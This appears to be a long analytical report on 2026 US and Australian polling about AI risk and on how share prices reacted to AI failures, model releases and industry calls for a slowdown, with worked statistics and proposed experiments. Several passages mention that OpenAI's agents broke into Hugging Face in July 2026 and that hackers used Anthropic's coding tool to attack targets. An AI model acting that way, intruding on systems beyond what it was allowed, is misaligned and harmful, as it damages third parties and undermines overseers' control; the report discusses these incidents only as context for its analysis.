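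Without a control group, one can't tell how much of the change the arguments caused. Some people may have given higher answers because they had guessed what the speaker hoped to find, although the survey was anonymous. Others may have thought harder the second time. Of the 129 people who answered at the start, 40 did not answer at the end, and they may have been the least convinced. If the organisers had randomly assigned half of the people who signed up to a lecture on another subject, comparing the two groups would have accounted for people thinking harder the second time and exposed any bias from people dropping out.

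The audience had also chosen to attend the talk, and even before it, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 poll of US voters. The talk might not change the views of people who would not choose to attend.

### How to test gains against losses

None of these experiments isolates the effect of presenting the same AI safety policy as a gain or as a loss, and none measures support for regulation or a pause after showing people an incident. The negative news article comes closest to showing one, but it listed many risks rather than describing a particular failure.

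A researcher could test for loss aversion by changing only the policy people start from. Suppose policy A requires six months of outside testing before each release, and experts expect two serious incidents in ten years under it. Policy B requires no such testing, and experts expect four incidents over the same period. Half the participants learn that A is in force and B is the proposed replacement, while the other half learn the reverse. Everyone receives the same facts about the consequences. If people care only about the consequences, both groups should favour A equally often.

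Loss aversion predicts that more people will favour A when they already have it. Let s be the value a person places on the extra safety, t the value of getting each model six months sooner, and λ the person's loss aversion. If sensitivity does not fall with size:

- from B, the person switches to A only if s > λt
- from A, the person switches to B only if t > λs

If losses weigh twice as much as equal gains (λ = 2), anyone who values the extra safety between half and twice as much as the extra speed will keep whichever policy is already in force.

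People may also stick with the existing policy because they assume that someone had good reasons for choosing it. A third group, told that neither policy is in force yet, would provide a baseline but would not rule out this explanation. The researcher could address it by telling everyone that a lottery had chosen the starting policy for a trial, so that its selection would not suggest expert approval.

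To measure λ, the researcher could ask how many months of delay people would accept in return for one fewer incident, and how many months sooner they would need the models in return for one more. People lose time in the first question and safety in the second, so a higher λ lowers the first answer and raises the second. If λ is the same for time and safety, the second answer divided by the first equals λ². For someone who accepts three months of delay but demands the models nine months sooner, the ratio is 3, so λ is the square root of 3, or about 1.7. If λ differs between time and safety, the ratio gives only the product of the two values.

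The same experiment could also test the effect of an incident. Some participants would read about an invented breach, some about an invented advance that earlier readers had rated as equally important, and some about neither. The researcher would then ask everyone whether they support a pause, both immediately and several weeks later, to see whether the effect lasts. Half of each group could also read that a Chinese company was about to catch up. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, Americans had no clear preference for international rules and Chinese respondents preferred national ones, so rivalry may already influence opinion in both countries.

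Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two groups, a researcher needs about 1,570 people in each. Testing whether an incident makes the effect of the starting policy 5 points larger means comparing two differences, which takes about 12,600 people in all.

Researchers could use a real incident, the break-in at Hugging Face, instead of inventing one, but many participants in both the treatment and control groups would already know about it. The experiment would then measure only the effect of reminding people.

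## What public surveys show, and how wording changes the answer

Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, and most already said so before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Later polls show little sign that the incidents changed many minds. But the results depend heavily on which answers the pollster offers. One poll that autumn found that 11% of Americans took a positive view of AI's effect on society, while another found that 42% did.

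### The polls of autumn 2026

Ipsos surveyed 1,277 US adults online for Reuters over four days ending on 20 September. When asked which was more important for the United States, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly, while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. On a separate question, 55% thought slowing AI down would be a good thing and 13% thought it would be bad. The other 32% weren't sure or didn't answer.

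The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few wanted to stop AI altogether and that people generally preferred to slow it down. Yet most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Doing both is hard unless China slows down too, but the poll did not make people choose between them.

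The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be to the government. About eight in ten people rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. But when Ipsos made people choose, only 23% put staying ahead first.

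### Did the incidents change opinion?

The best evidence comes from pollsters who ask the same question before and after an event. In September, 39% of people told Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society, compared with 36% in August. If the August sample was about the same size, the standard error of the change is:

√(0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277 + 0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,277) = 1.9 percentage points

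The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7, so opinion may not have moved at all. The September figure was the highest since Ipsos began asking in March, but if it asked every month and opinion never changed, the latest of the seven readings would still be the highest by chance one time in seven.

Even a definite rise would have been hard to explain, because between the two polls OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and disclosed six more incidents, and Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In the September poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Respondents may have been reacting to the companies' warnings as much as to what the agents did.

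Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62% of registered voters told Ipsos that AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk. That poll ended on 5 October, and the share was roughly the same in August 2025, so the comparison spans all the summer's incidents. A differently worded question had produced a similar figure three years earlier, when 61% of Americans said they believed AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).

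This stability doesn't prove that people ignored the incidents. Someone whose estimate of the chance of losing control of AI rises from 5% to 20% will agree both before and after that it *could* happen. Asking people how likely they think it is would reveal that change.

Opinion turned against AI before the summer. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points since April 2025, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). In a longer series from the polling organisation Gallup (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly slipped from 31% to 27% in 2026. An annual survey can't link such changes to a particular week, and the summer's incidents can't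 have caused the Quinnipiac rise because it came before them.

People's priorities don't seem to have shifted either. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025, eight in ten voters favoured developing AI carefully, and two in ten favoured moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. The 73% who chose safety in September 2026 is, if anything, a smaller share, though the wording was different and the earlier poll covered only registered voters.

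One reason may be that most people judge AI by what it will do to jobs, and an agent breaking into a software company doesn't change their view of that. In the CBS poll, people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways, whereas age and party made little difference. In an October Ipsos poll, 84% of voters said AI threatened American workers, compared with 73% for large corporations and 60% for illegal immigration.

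The incidents may instead have changed which dangers people worry about. In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 73% of people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Answers to the same question from before July would show whether fear of hacking had grown.

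### Why jumps are hard to detect

Repeated polls need large samples to detect small changes. Ipsos polls about 1,280 people each month, which gives it an 80% chance of detecting a change of five or six percentage points, and it will often miss smaller ones. Most surveys of attitudes to AI provide only a snapshot rather than tracking change over time, according to Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics.

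The sociologist Jason Jones measures support for AI development daily, so researchers can compare the days just before an event with the days just after it. But a poll of 100 people a day needs about 44 days of answers on each side of an event to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point change. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July and began releasing GPT-6 Astra 44 days later, on 3 September. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents in between. Even a daily poll would therefore have trouble separating the effects of these events unless one effect was large.

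Surveying the same people repeatedly removes the chance differences between samples. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys that the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center conducted with largely the same panel, from 17 February to 20 March and from 16 June to 19 July 2026. The second round closed two days before OpenAI's admission, so it is a good baseline, and a third round could show who changed their minds.

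None of these series isolates the effect of a capability gain. Astra's release and the September setbacks happened between the same two Ipsos polls, so the monthly figures cannot show whether people responded more strongly to the release or to the setbacks.

### How the options change the answer

The table compares the results several pollsters got in 2026 when they asked whether AI was moving too fast. The Fox News figures come from RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Pew figures from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and the May figures from YouGov (2026).

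| Poll | Date (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| Pew | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The share of respondents who thought AI was moving too fast was 63% in Pew's February poll and 64% in AP-NORC's September poll. But 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, compared with almost none of AP-NORC's. Among people with an opinion, the share was 75% in Pew's poll and 65% in AP-NORC's. Concern therefore held steady or fell by 10 points, depending on how one treats the unsure. The difference between the pollsters' methods has a larger effect than the incidents could plausibly have had.

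YouGov's own results show the same problem. Three weeks after the poll in the table, it asked a similar question, and Democrats, Republicans and independents were all less likely to say "too fast" (YouGov, 2026). But the share who thought the pace was about right also fell, from 27% to 22%, as did the share who thought it too slow. All three shares can fall only if some respondents are counted outside them, so the second poll must have included people who gave none of the three answers, presumably because they were not sure.

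Changing one word can matter too. Fox News asked whether the *use* of AI was moving too quickly, according to its *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. RealClearPolling's summary omits "use". A nurse who resents a new AI tool at her hospital may think that the use of AI is spreading too fast but have no opinion about how fast OpenAI should train its next model.

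The gap between 11% and 42% also comes from the answer options. In Reuters/Ipsos's September poll, 39% called AI's impact on society negative, 11% called it positive, and half were not sure or did not answer. In the October poll for ABC and the Washington Post, also by Ipsos, 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good, so almost everyone chose a side. If everyone who already had an opinion kept it between the polls, the undecided half split 31 to 18 in favour of AI. This is only a rough guide, because the questions and samples differed. People without a firm opinion may therefore be less hostile to AI than those with one, in which case leaving them out would make the public look more negative.

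Answers to questions about extinction vary even more. In the October poll for ABC and the Post, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, about half the share of voters who told Reuters/Ipsos that month that AI could put humanity's future at risk. The two results are compatible, because a person who puts the chance at 5% can agree that AI could put humanity's future at risk without considering the risk high. But campaigners can quote the higher figure and sceptics the lower one, both from reputable polls.

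Questions with only two options produce the largest majorities for caution. In a 2025 poll by Axios and Harris, 77% of people wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, while 23% favoured advancing rapidly, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). The wording favours the first option, since few people want companies to get AI wrong. In Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment, where safety was part of a larger package, Americans chose it over innovation only about 65% of the time.

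### What Australians would give up

Researchers in Australia quantified the trade-off between delay and risk in the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), which had 933 respondents. They compiled the technical report in November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026).

Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes the two questions that matter most here. In the first, 80% of people supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. The implied price is:

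10 years ÷ 4.5 percentage points = 2.2 years of delay per point of risk

Four in five people would accept a delay at least that long, and a majority supported even a delay of 50 years. If the reduction in risk was the same, the typical respondent would wait 11 years or more to remove one percentage point of risk.

In the second question, people could accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. About half refused. This suggests that the typical respondent considers a 1% risk of catastrophe roughly as bad as the two benefits together are good.

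A simple model helps show how strict these answers are. Suppose a person expects to live another 40 years, AI would add 20, and a catastrophe would kill her at once. If she takes the 1% risk, her life expectancy is 0.99 × 60 = 59.4 years, compared with 40 if she refuses. She should accept any risk up to 33%, where her life expectancy is still about 40 years (0.67 × 60).

The same person would accept a ten-year delay but not a 50-year one. Without a delay, she faces the 5% risk and can expect 0.95 × 60 = 57 years. If she has a 95% chance of surviving the ten-year delay and then faces a 0.5% risk, she can expect about 58.7 years. But she will probably die before a 50-year delay ends, so she gets only her original 40 years.

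| Choice | Life expectancy if she says yes | Life expectancy if she says no | Her best answer | What Australians said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay AI by 10 years, cutting risk from 5% to 0.5% | 58.7 | 57 | Yes | 80% yes |
| Delay AI by 50 years, with the same cut | 40 | 57 | No | A majority yes |
| Accept a 1% risk for 20 more years of life | 59.4 | 40 | Yes | About half no |

People who cared only about the length of their own lives would therefore have answered two of the three questions differently. Loss aversion and the tendency to overweight small risks are too weak to explain the gap. Tversky and Kahneman's median student treated a 1% chance of a loss as if it were about three and a half times as likely. Doubling that for loss aversion means weighing the risk about seven times too heavily, but the person in the model would have to weigh it some 50 times too heavily to refuse, so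 she should still accept it easily.

Perhaps the respondents were thinking of other people. A catastrophe would also kill their children and prevent future generations from existing, and many would think it wrong to risk strangers' lives to extend their own. Others may have refused the risk because they didn't believe AI would solve climate change.

The delay question also starts with a danger that already exists and that people can reduce, whereas in the other question they have to accept a danger in return for something. That makes the risk feel like a loss and refusal feel safe. As Noetel describes it, the delay question also included nothing about what AI would bring, so people didn't have to think about the cures they would wait for. Both differences should make people look cautious. Since 80% accepted the delay and half refused the 1% risk, at least 30% must have done both.

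For a fairer comparison, researchers could reverse the delay question, as in the test for loss aversion described earlier, and ask people how many years sooner AI would have to arrive for them to accept an increase in risk from 0.5% to 5%.

The answers also change surprisingly little with the size of the sacrifice. More than six in ten of the people who accepted a ten-year delay would presumably have accepted 50 years as well. This may mean that they care enormously about safety, or that both numbers sounded like "a long time". If the second explanation is right, the figure of 11 years per point can't be taken literally.

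SARA's best-known result has a similar weakness. According to Noetel, 94% of Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. But 80% of the same people supported a plan that would leave a 0.5% risk of catastrophe. If the catastrophe killed 10 million people, that risk would mean 50,000 expected deaths, or more than 300 years of air crashes. Respondents may have supported the plan only because 0.5% is better than 5%, since zero wasn't an option. Still, the aviation figure is better evidence of what people hope for than of the least safety they would accept.

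### When usefulness counts for more

Not every survey finds that risk dominates. In Germany, Brauner and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping public perception of artificial intelligence*, had 1,100 people rate 71 statements about what AI might do in future, in areas from medicine to war. Participants rated the risk, the benefit and the overall value of each. The researchers then estimated how the first two ratings predicted the third:

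value = 0.710 × benefit − 0.504 × risk

The value, benefit and risk ratings are all in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings vary from one scenario to another. A scenario that is one standard deviation higher than another on both benefit and risk scores about 0.2 higher on value. Benefit has 1.4 times the weight of risk, whereas loss aversion would suggest that risk weighs more.

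The result does not show that Germans would accept more danger in return for more capable AI. The missing unit is a problem here too, because one standard deviation of benefit isn't necessarily as important as one of risk. People may also have trouble separating how useful something is from how good it is overall, which would inflate the weight on benefit. The study also compares one use of AI with another. Someone can value medical AI highly because it is useful and still want the government to make safety its first aim, as German respondents did in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey.

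### Why people use what they distrust

AI use has grown quickly while opinion of it has worsened. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 72% of US adults had used at least one major AI tool in July 2026, up from 50% in November 2024. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share who used AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, while the share who never used it in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38%. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describe rising use alongside negative views. OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in.

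People who use chatbots may still mean it when they tell pollsters they want AI development to slow down. They choose whether to use a chatbot knowing that everyone else will use it anyway, whereas pollsters are asking them what everyone should do.

Suppose a chatbot is worth $200 a year to someone who would also pay $1,000 a year for slower and safer development. If she alone out of 1.2 billion users stops using it, and development slows in proportion to the number who quit, she gains $1,000 ÷ 1.2 billion, or less than a ten-thousandth of a cent, and loses $200. So she keeps using it. With the same preferences, she would support a law that slowed every company and cost her half of the chatbot's value, because she would gain $1,000 and lose $100.

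The October poll for ABC and the Post supports this explanation, though the gap is modest. Half of Americans said AI was good for them personally and 42% said it was good for society, so at least 8% thought it was good for them but not for society. Young people are a more striking case. Gallup reports that Generation Z adults have become more negative about AI despite adopting it, and 65% of people under 30 told ABC and the Post that AI was bad for society, more than in any other age group.

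Some people also use AI because their employer expects it. NORC found that daily use at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025. When an employee has to write reports with a chatbot, her use of it reflects her manager's preference rather than her own.

Looking at individuals removes part of the contradiction. In Annenberg's first round, 34% of heavy users took a negative view of AI, compared with 46% of non-users. Using AI may make people like it more, or people who like it may use it more. Annenberg's panel could help separate these explanations, because researchers can check whether people who started using AI between the rounds became less negative. Some Australians also say that distrust keeps them from using AI. When SARA's researchers asked what stopped people from using it, 57% mentioned privacy and 32% said they did not trust the companies that make it.

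There are still good reasons to doubt the polls. Respondents give up nothing by saying they support a ten-year delay, and economists call such statements *cheap talk*. Votes would be better evidence of what people want, but AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither main party to handle AI well, so many people who want a slowdown may not know whom to vote for.

People also tend to agree with statements pollsters give them, a tendency called *agreement bias*. It probably raises the share who rate human control as very important, but it should also raise the share who say the same of innovation. The gap of about 30 points between those two answers in AP-NORC's poll is therefore more reliable than either figure. Two-way choices avoid agreement bias because they don't offer a single statement to agree with. But they push people without an opinion into giving one, as the 42% who called AI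 good for society suggest.

Some polls are sponsored or conducted by people who advocate for AI regulation. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, commissioned a 2023 YouGov poll in which 72% of people wanted to slow AI development. Noetel, one of SARA's researchers, uses the survey's results to argue for mandatory safety testing. This advocacy doesn't make the answers false. YouGov's May 2026 poll for The Economist had no advocacy sponsor, and 71% of people said AI was moving too fast, though that is a milder claim than wanting to slow it down.

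A sponsor has more influence over which question gets asked. SARA's researchers asked how long people would wait for a safer technology. An AI company could ask the same 933 Australians whether they would delay a cancer treatment by ten years because of a danger that experts disagree about, and might well find that most would not.

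## How investors price failures, advances and slowdowns

Investors lose money if they misjudge news, unlike people who answer a poll. Share prices also allow good and bad news to be compared in the same unit, the percentage change in a company's value. But they reflect only what the news means for shareholders, and leave out any harm that the company never has to pay for.

### How an event study works

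Researchers begin with how a share normally moves. They take its daily returns from a few months before the event and estimate two numbers. The first, β, is the percentage by which the share tends to move when the market moves 1%. The second, α, is its average daily return when the market doesn't move. The part of the day's return that these numbers can't explain is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

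The cumulative abnormal return (CAR) is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days. Suppose a company has α = 0.05% and β = 1.2, and news of a failure breaks on a Tuesday.

| Day | Share's return | Market's return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −0.50% | −0.20% | −0.19% | −0.31% |
| Tuesday | −4.00% | −1.00% | −1.15% | −2.85% |
| Wednesday | +1.00% | +0.50% | +0.65% | +0.35% |
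| Total | −3.50% | −0.70% | −0.69% | −2.81% |

The cumulative abnormal return (CAR) is −2.81%. The window includes Monday in case the news leaked, and Wednesday in case investors overreacted at first. A longer window would capture slower reactions, but also more unrelated news.

The method works well for news about one company but badly for news about AI as a whole, because that news also moves the market used as the benchmark. Suppose AI companies make up 40% of the market and a warning lowers all their shares by 5%. The market falls 2% even if no other share moves. For an AI company with β = 1.5, the formula attributes 3 points of the fall to the market, leaving an abnormal return of only −2%. A supermarket chain with β = 1 whose shares didn't move would show an abnormal return of +2%. Researchers can use an index without AI companies instead, but companies that AI doesn't affect are getting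 harder to find.

The other difficulty is that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded in the summer of 2026. Researchers have to use the share prices of companies that owned part of them, which barely reflect the news when the stake is small. If OpenAI makes up a tenth of an owner's value, news that cuts OpenAI's value by 20% lowers the owner's by 2%, and a share price can fall that much on an ordinary day.

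Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, are a possible substitute. Mowshowitz infers from them that Anthropic's value fell by about 4% on the news of its third-quarter revenue, which had grown 45% in three months. Researchers could also study the July disclosures this way if enough people were betting at the time.

### What failures have cost shareholders

Companies lose value when their AI services fail, according to an event study of 120 failures at listed companies (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024, *Are companies better off with AI?*). Small companies lost more than large ones. Share prices fell most after failures of accuracy, followed by those of safety, privacy and fairness. This order probably reflects lost business more than harm to people, since customers quickly abandon a service that gives wrong answers, while people treated unfairly may never find out.

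Song and colleagues also found that more recent failures did more damage than earlier ones. If investors had come to see failures as normal, the effect should have shrunk. But companies also rely on AI more than they used to, so a failure today may threaten a larger share of their profits.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger loss, with an average CAR of −21.04% after AI incidents. The study covered only five US companies, so one disaster could account for most of the result. For example, four companies losing 5% each and one losing about 85% would give the same average. These companies also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than others, and investors may have been reacting partly to that. The rest of the financial industry lost just 0.13% over three days.

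Cyberattacks have a longer record. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, examined incidents at listed companies from 2012 to 2022 and found an average loss of 0.89%. This loss was highly statistically significant by the usual test, but they could no longer distinguish it from zero after correcting the test for two biases.

One bias arises because share prices swing more than usual when there is news, so calm days before the event make the result look too certain. The other arises because similar companies' shares move together. If 100 incidents each have a correlation of 0.1 with every other, the true standard error is larger than the simple formula implies by a factor of:

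√(1 + 99 × 0.1) = 3.3

An average loss that looks conclusive at four standard errors from zero is only 1.2 away after the correction, and could easily be due to chance. Studies of AI failures need the same correction because the failures often involve similar companies and come in batches, as with the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed together in September.

Some kinds of attack did appear to reduce companies' value. Data breaches cost companies 1.3% on average, or $1.9 billion, and healthcare companies lost 5.2%, while ransomware had no detectable effect. However, Maréchal and colleagues tested many categories, and a few could look significant by chance.

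Earlier researchers disagree about how long such losses last. In the summary by Maréchal and colleagues, Lending, Minnick and Schorno (2018) found that companies were still 3.5% behind a year after a breach, but Tosun (2021) found a significant fall only on the day after the announcement.

These figures measure how data breaches affect the companies that were hacked. The break-in at Hugging Face resembles a data breach, but OpenAI was the intruder, so the figures are a poor guide to what its investors stood to lose. They had to worry about lawsuits, regulation and whether the company could control its next model.

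### What advances are worth

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured how investors respond to new models. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of worldwide use. They tracked weekly growth in text processed, money spent and number of users from January 2024 to April 2026, then estimated how closely each listed company's share price followed that growth.

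Shares in the most exposed companies beat those in the least exposed by 1.7% over the five days around releases by frontier developers. After Borri and colleagues adjusted for other factors known to drive returns, the gap was 0.9% and significant only at the 10% level. Releases by other developers had weaker effects.

A gap of 1.7% doesn't show that investors as a whole welcomed the releases. Exposed shares might have risen 1.7% while the others didn't change, or risen 0.5% while the others fell 1.2%. Shareholders overall would have gained in the first case but might not have in the second.

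Share prices also responded to most of AI's progress outside release weeks. Over the whole period, shares in the companies most exposed to AI beat those in the least exposed by 0.60% a week, and the gap was 0.34% when Borri and colleagues left out the weeks with frontier releases. Investors seem to price in the models they expect before release, so an event study of launches will understate how much investors value advances relative to breaches, which are harder to predict.

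ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was more of a surprise. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) sorted companies by how much of their employees' work AI could do. After the release, shares in the most exposed companies rose about 5% relative to shares in the least exposed.

Advances can also be bad news for shareholders. In early 2026, Anthropic promoted its AI for modernising old software, such as the programs banks still run in COBOL, a decades-old programming language. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, measured share returns around 24 February, when investors took notice. Over three days, shares in eight companies that earn money from maintaining or modernising such systems fell 6.39% relative to those of a group of seven software companies.

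Gong expected banks, insurers and payment companies to do better, because AI could make modernisation cheaper for them. But the 16 in the sample also lost 2.61%. Investors may have worried that the same tools would help new competitors, or bank shares may have fallen that week for other reasons. Gong calls the results exploratory, and chose 24 February partly because that date separated the groups most clearly, which tends to exaggerate the effect.

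### Failures and advances on one scale

None of these studies measures failures and advances on the same scale.

| News | Whose shares | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber incidents (Maréchal and colleagues) | Companies attacked | The market | −0.89%, not significant |
| AI incidents (Durongkadej and colleagues) | Five US financial companies | Expected return | −21.04% |
| Frontier model releases (Borri and colleagues) | Companies most exposed to AI | Companies least exposed | +1.7%, or +0.9% adjusted |
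| AI for old software (Gong) | Companies that service old software | Seven software companies | −6.39% |

The 1.3% loss after a data breach and the 0.9% gain around a model release aren't comparable. The breaches happened to hospitals and shops between 2012 and 2022, while the gain is a difference between two groups of companies, most of which didn't release the models. It therefore means nothing that the ratio of the loss to the gain, 1.4, is close to the 1.5 in Slovic's data on trust.

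A better study would follow companies that both release frontier models and suffer failures, such as Alphabet (Google's parent company), and use the same event window and measure for both. If cumulative abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, a researcher would need about 140 failures and 140 releases for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference in average size. The researcher would also have to match failures and releases of similar importance, ideally before seeing the returns.

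### Which AI risks investors demand payment for

Investors can care about a risk without reacting visibly to any one event. If some shares do badly whenever a certain danger grows, cautious investors will hold them only if they offer a higher average return. Economists call such a risk *priced*.

Shen (2026) looked for such premiums in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, using 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risks from 2016 to 2025. Shen used a computer to sort the articles into recurring topics, then matched these to the seven categories of a public database of AI risks. This produced daily measures of news about privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Shen checked whether shares that moved with unexpected changes in each measure earned higher returns.

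Only the measure labelled "misinformation" passed the test reliably. After adjustment for other factors, the shares most exposed to it returned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than the least exposed, or about 6% to 7% a year. The result held in all 30 versions of the main test.

The label is misleading, because the peaks in this measure came mostly from policy news, such as the EU's AI Act, US executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen suggests that such news reduces uncertainty about the rules. Shares that benefit from this clarity do badly when the rules are unclear, so investors want compensation for holding them.

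The results don't show whether investors price safety setbacks. The database has a category for unsafe or unreliable AI systems, but none of the article topics produced a usable measure of it. Shen had expected such news to carry no premium, because technical failures at this stage mostly affect particular companies and investors can protect themselves by diversifying. This argument is less convincing after 2026. If one developer's accident can lead to regulation of the whole industry, as Anthropic warned, diversification offers much less protection.

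### What companies tell their shareholders

US law requires listed companies to tell investors about *material* risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies that provided or used the systems, and checked whether each company had warned investors about that kind of risk beforehand.

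In half of the incidents, the company mentioned the relevant risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Companies disclosed the risk for 67% of failures of the technology itself, such as errors, unreliable systems and security flaws, but for only 2% of incidents involving harms to society at large, such as disinformation. A company can lose customers or a lawsuit over a faulty product, but few people can sue over damage to public debate.

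Companies failed to disclose the relevant risk in 68% of incidents in 2022, but in only 26% in the first half of 2026. They still rarely discuss what happened. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and only 1% of incidents led a company to revise its warning with details of the case. When a filing already covered the risk, the company usually left the passage unchanged or changed it in ways unrelated to the incident.

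A general warning can soften the reaction to a later failure, which affects event studies. Allmendinger and colleagues cite work by Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had disclosed the risk, perhaps because investors had already allowed for it. Alternatively, the companies that disclose AI risks may be mostly very large, and Song and colleagues found that failures hurt large companies less. Eight companies account for 87% of the disclosed incidents.

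The matching is also generous, because a sentence saying that AI may produce errors counts as disclosure of almost any error. The true record is therefore worse than these figures suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because neither was filing reports with the US securities regulator during the period. OpenAI is linked to more recorded incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

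On 26 October, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed for a stock market listing. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

Anthropic was also more specific than most companies. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI acts on its own. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes another case from the filing, in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding tool in September 2025 to attack roughly 30 targets and broke into a few.

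A long list of warnings is weak evidence of candour, because it also protects a company from being sued for hiding something. Mowshowitz thinks that, to sound like a normal company, Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic estimates in the filing that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*). That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33.2 billion in revenue, which gives an idea of what strict enforcement would cost.

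### The sell-off of 14 September 2026

Several AI-related stocks fell sharply after the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Dario Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with him. On Monday, the chipmaker Nvidia fell 3% to $210.96, its rivals AMD and Intel fell 4% and 6%, and SoftBank, a Japanese company that owns part of OpenAI, fell 11%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*. Earlier in the day, AMD had been down 5.6% and SoftBank 13.2%, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*.

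The September sell-off could mean that investors feared slower progress more than rogue agents. Testing this would require abnormal returns for the same shares on 21 and 22 July, after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Coverage of the sell-off doesn't include those returns.

Business Standard's *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100 index of large, mostly technology companies fell to a six-week low on 14 September. The index had therefore been lower around the start of August, about two weeks after OpenAI's admission. This is consistent with both a fall in July followed by a recovery and a steady rise that the break-in did not interrupt.

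The pattern of losses on 14 September suggests that investors were worried about a slowdown. Shares in companies that supply AI data centre construction fell the most. In early trading, Lam Research and Applied Materials, which make equipment for chip factories, were down 8% and 7%, and the power company Bloom Energy was down 8.9%. Meta and Amazon, which buy the chips, were down a little over 1.4%. If developers train fewer large models, suppliers lose orders, but the companies that buy chips also save money.

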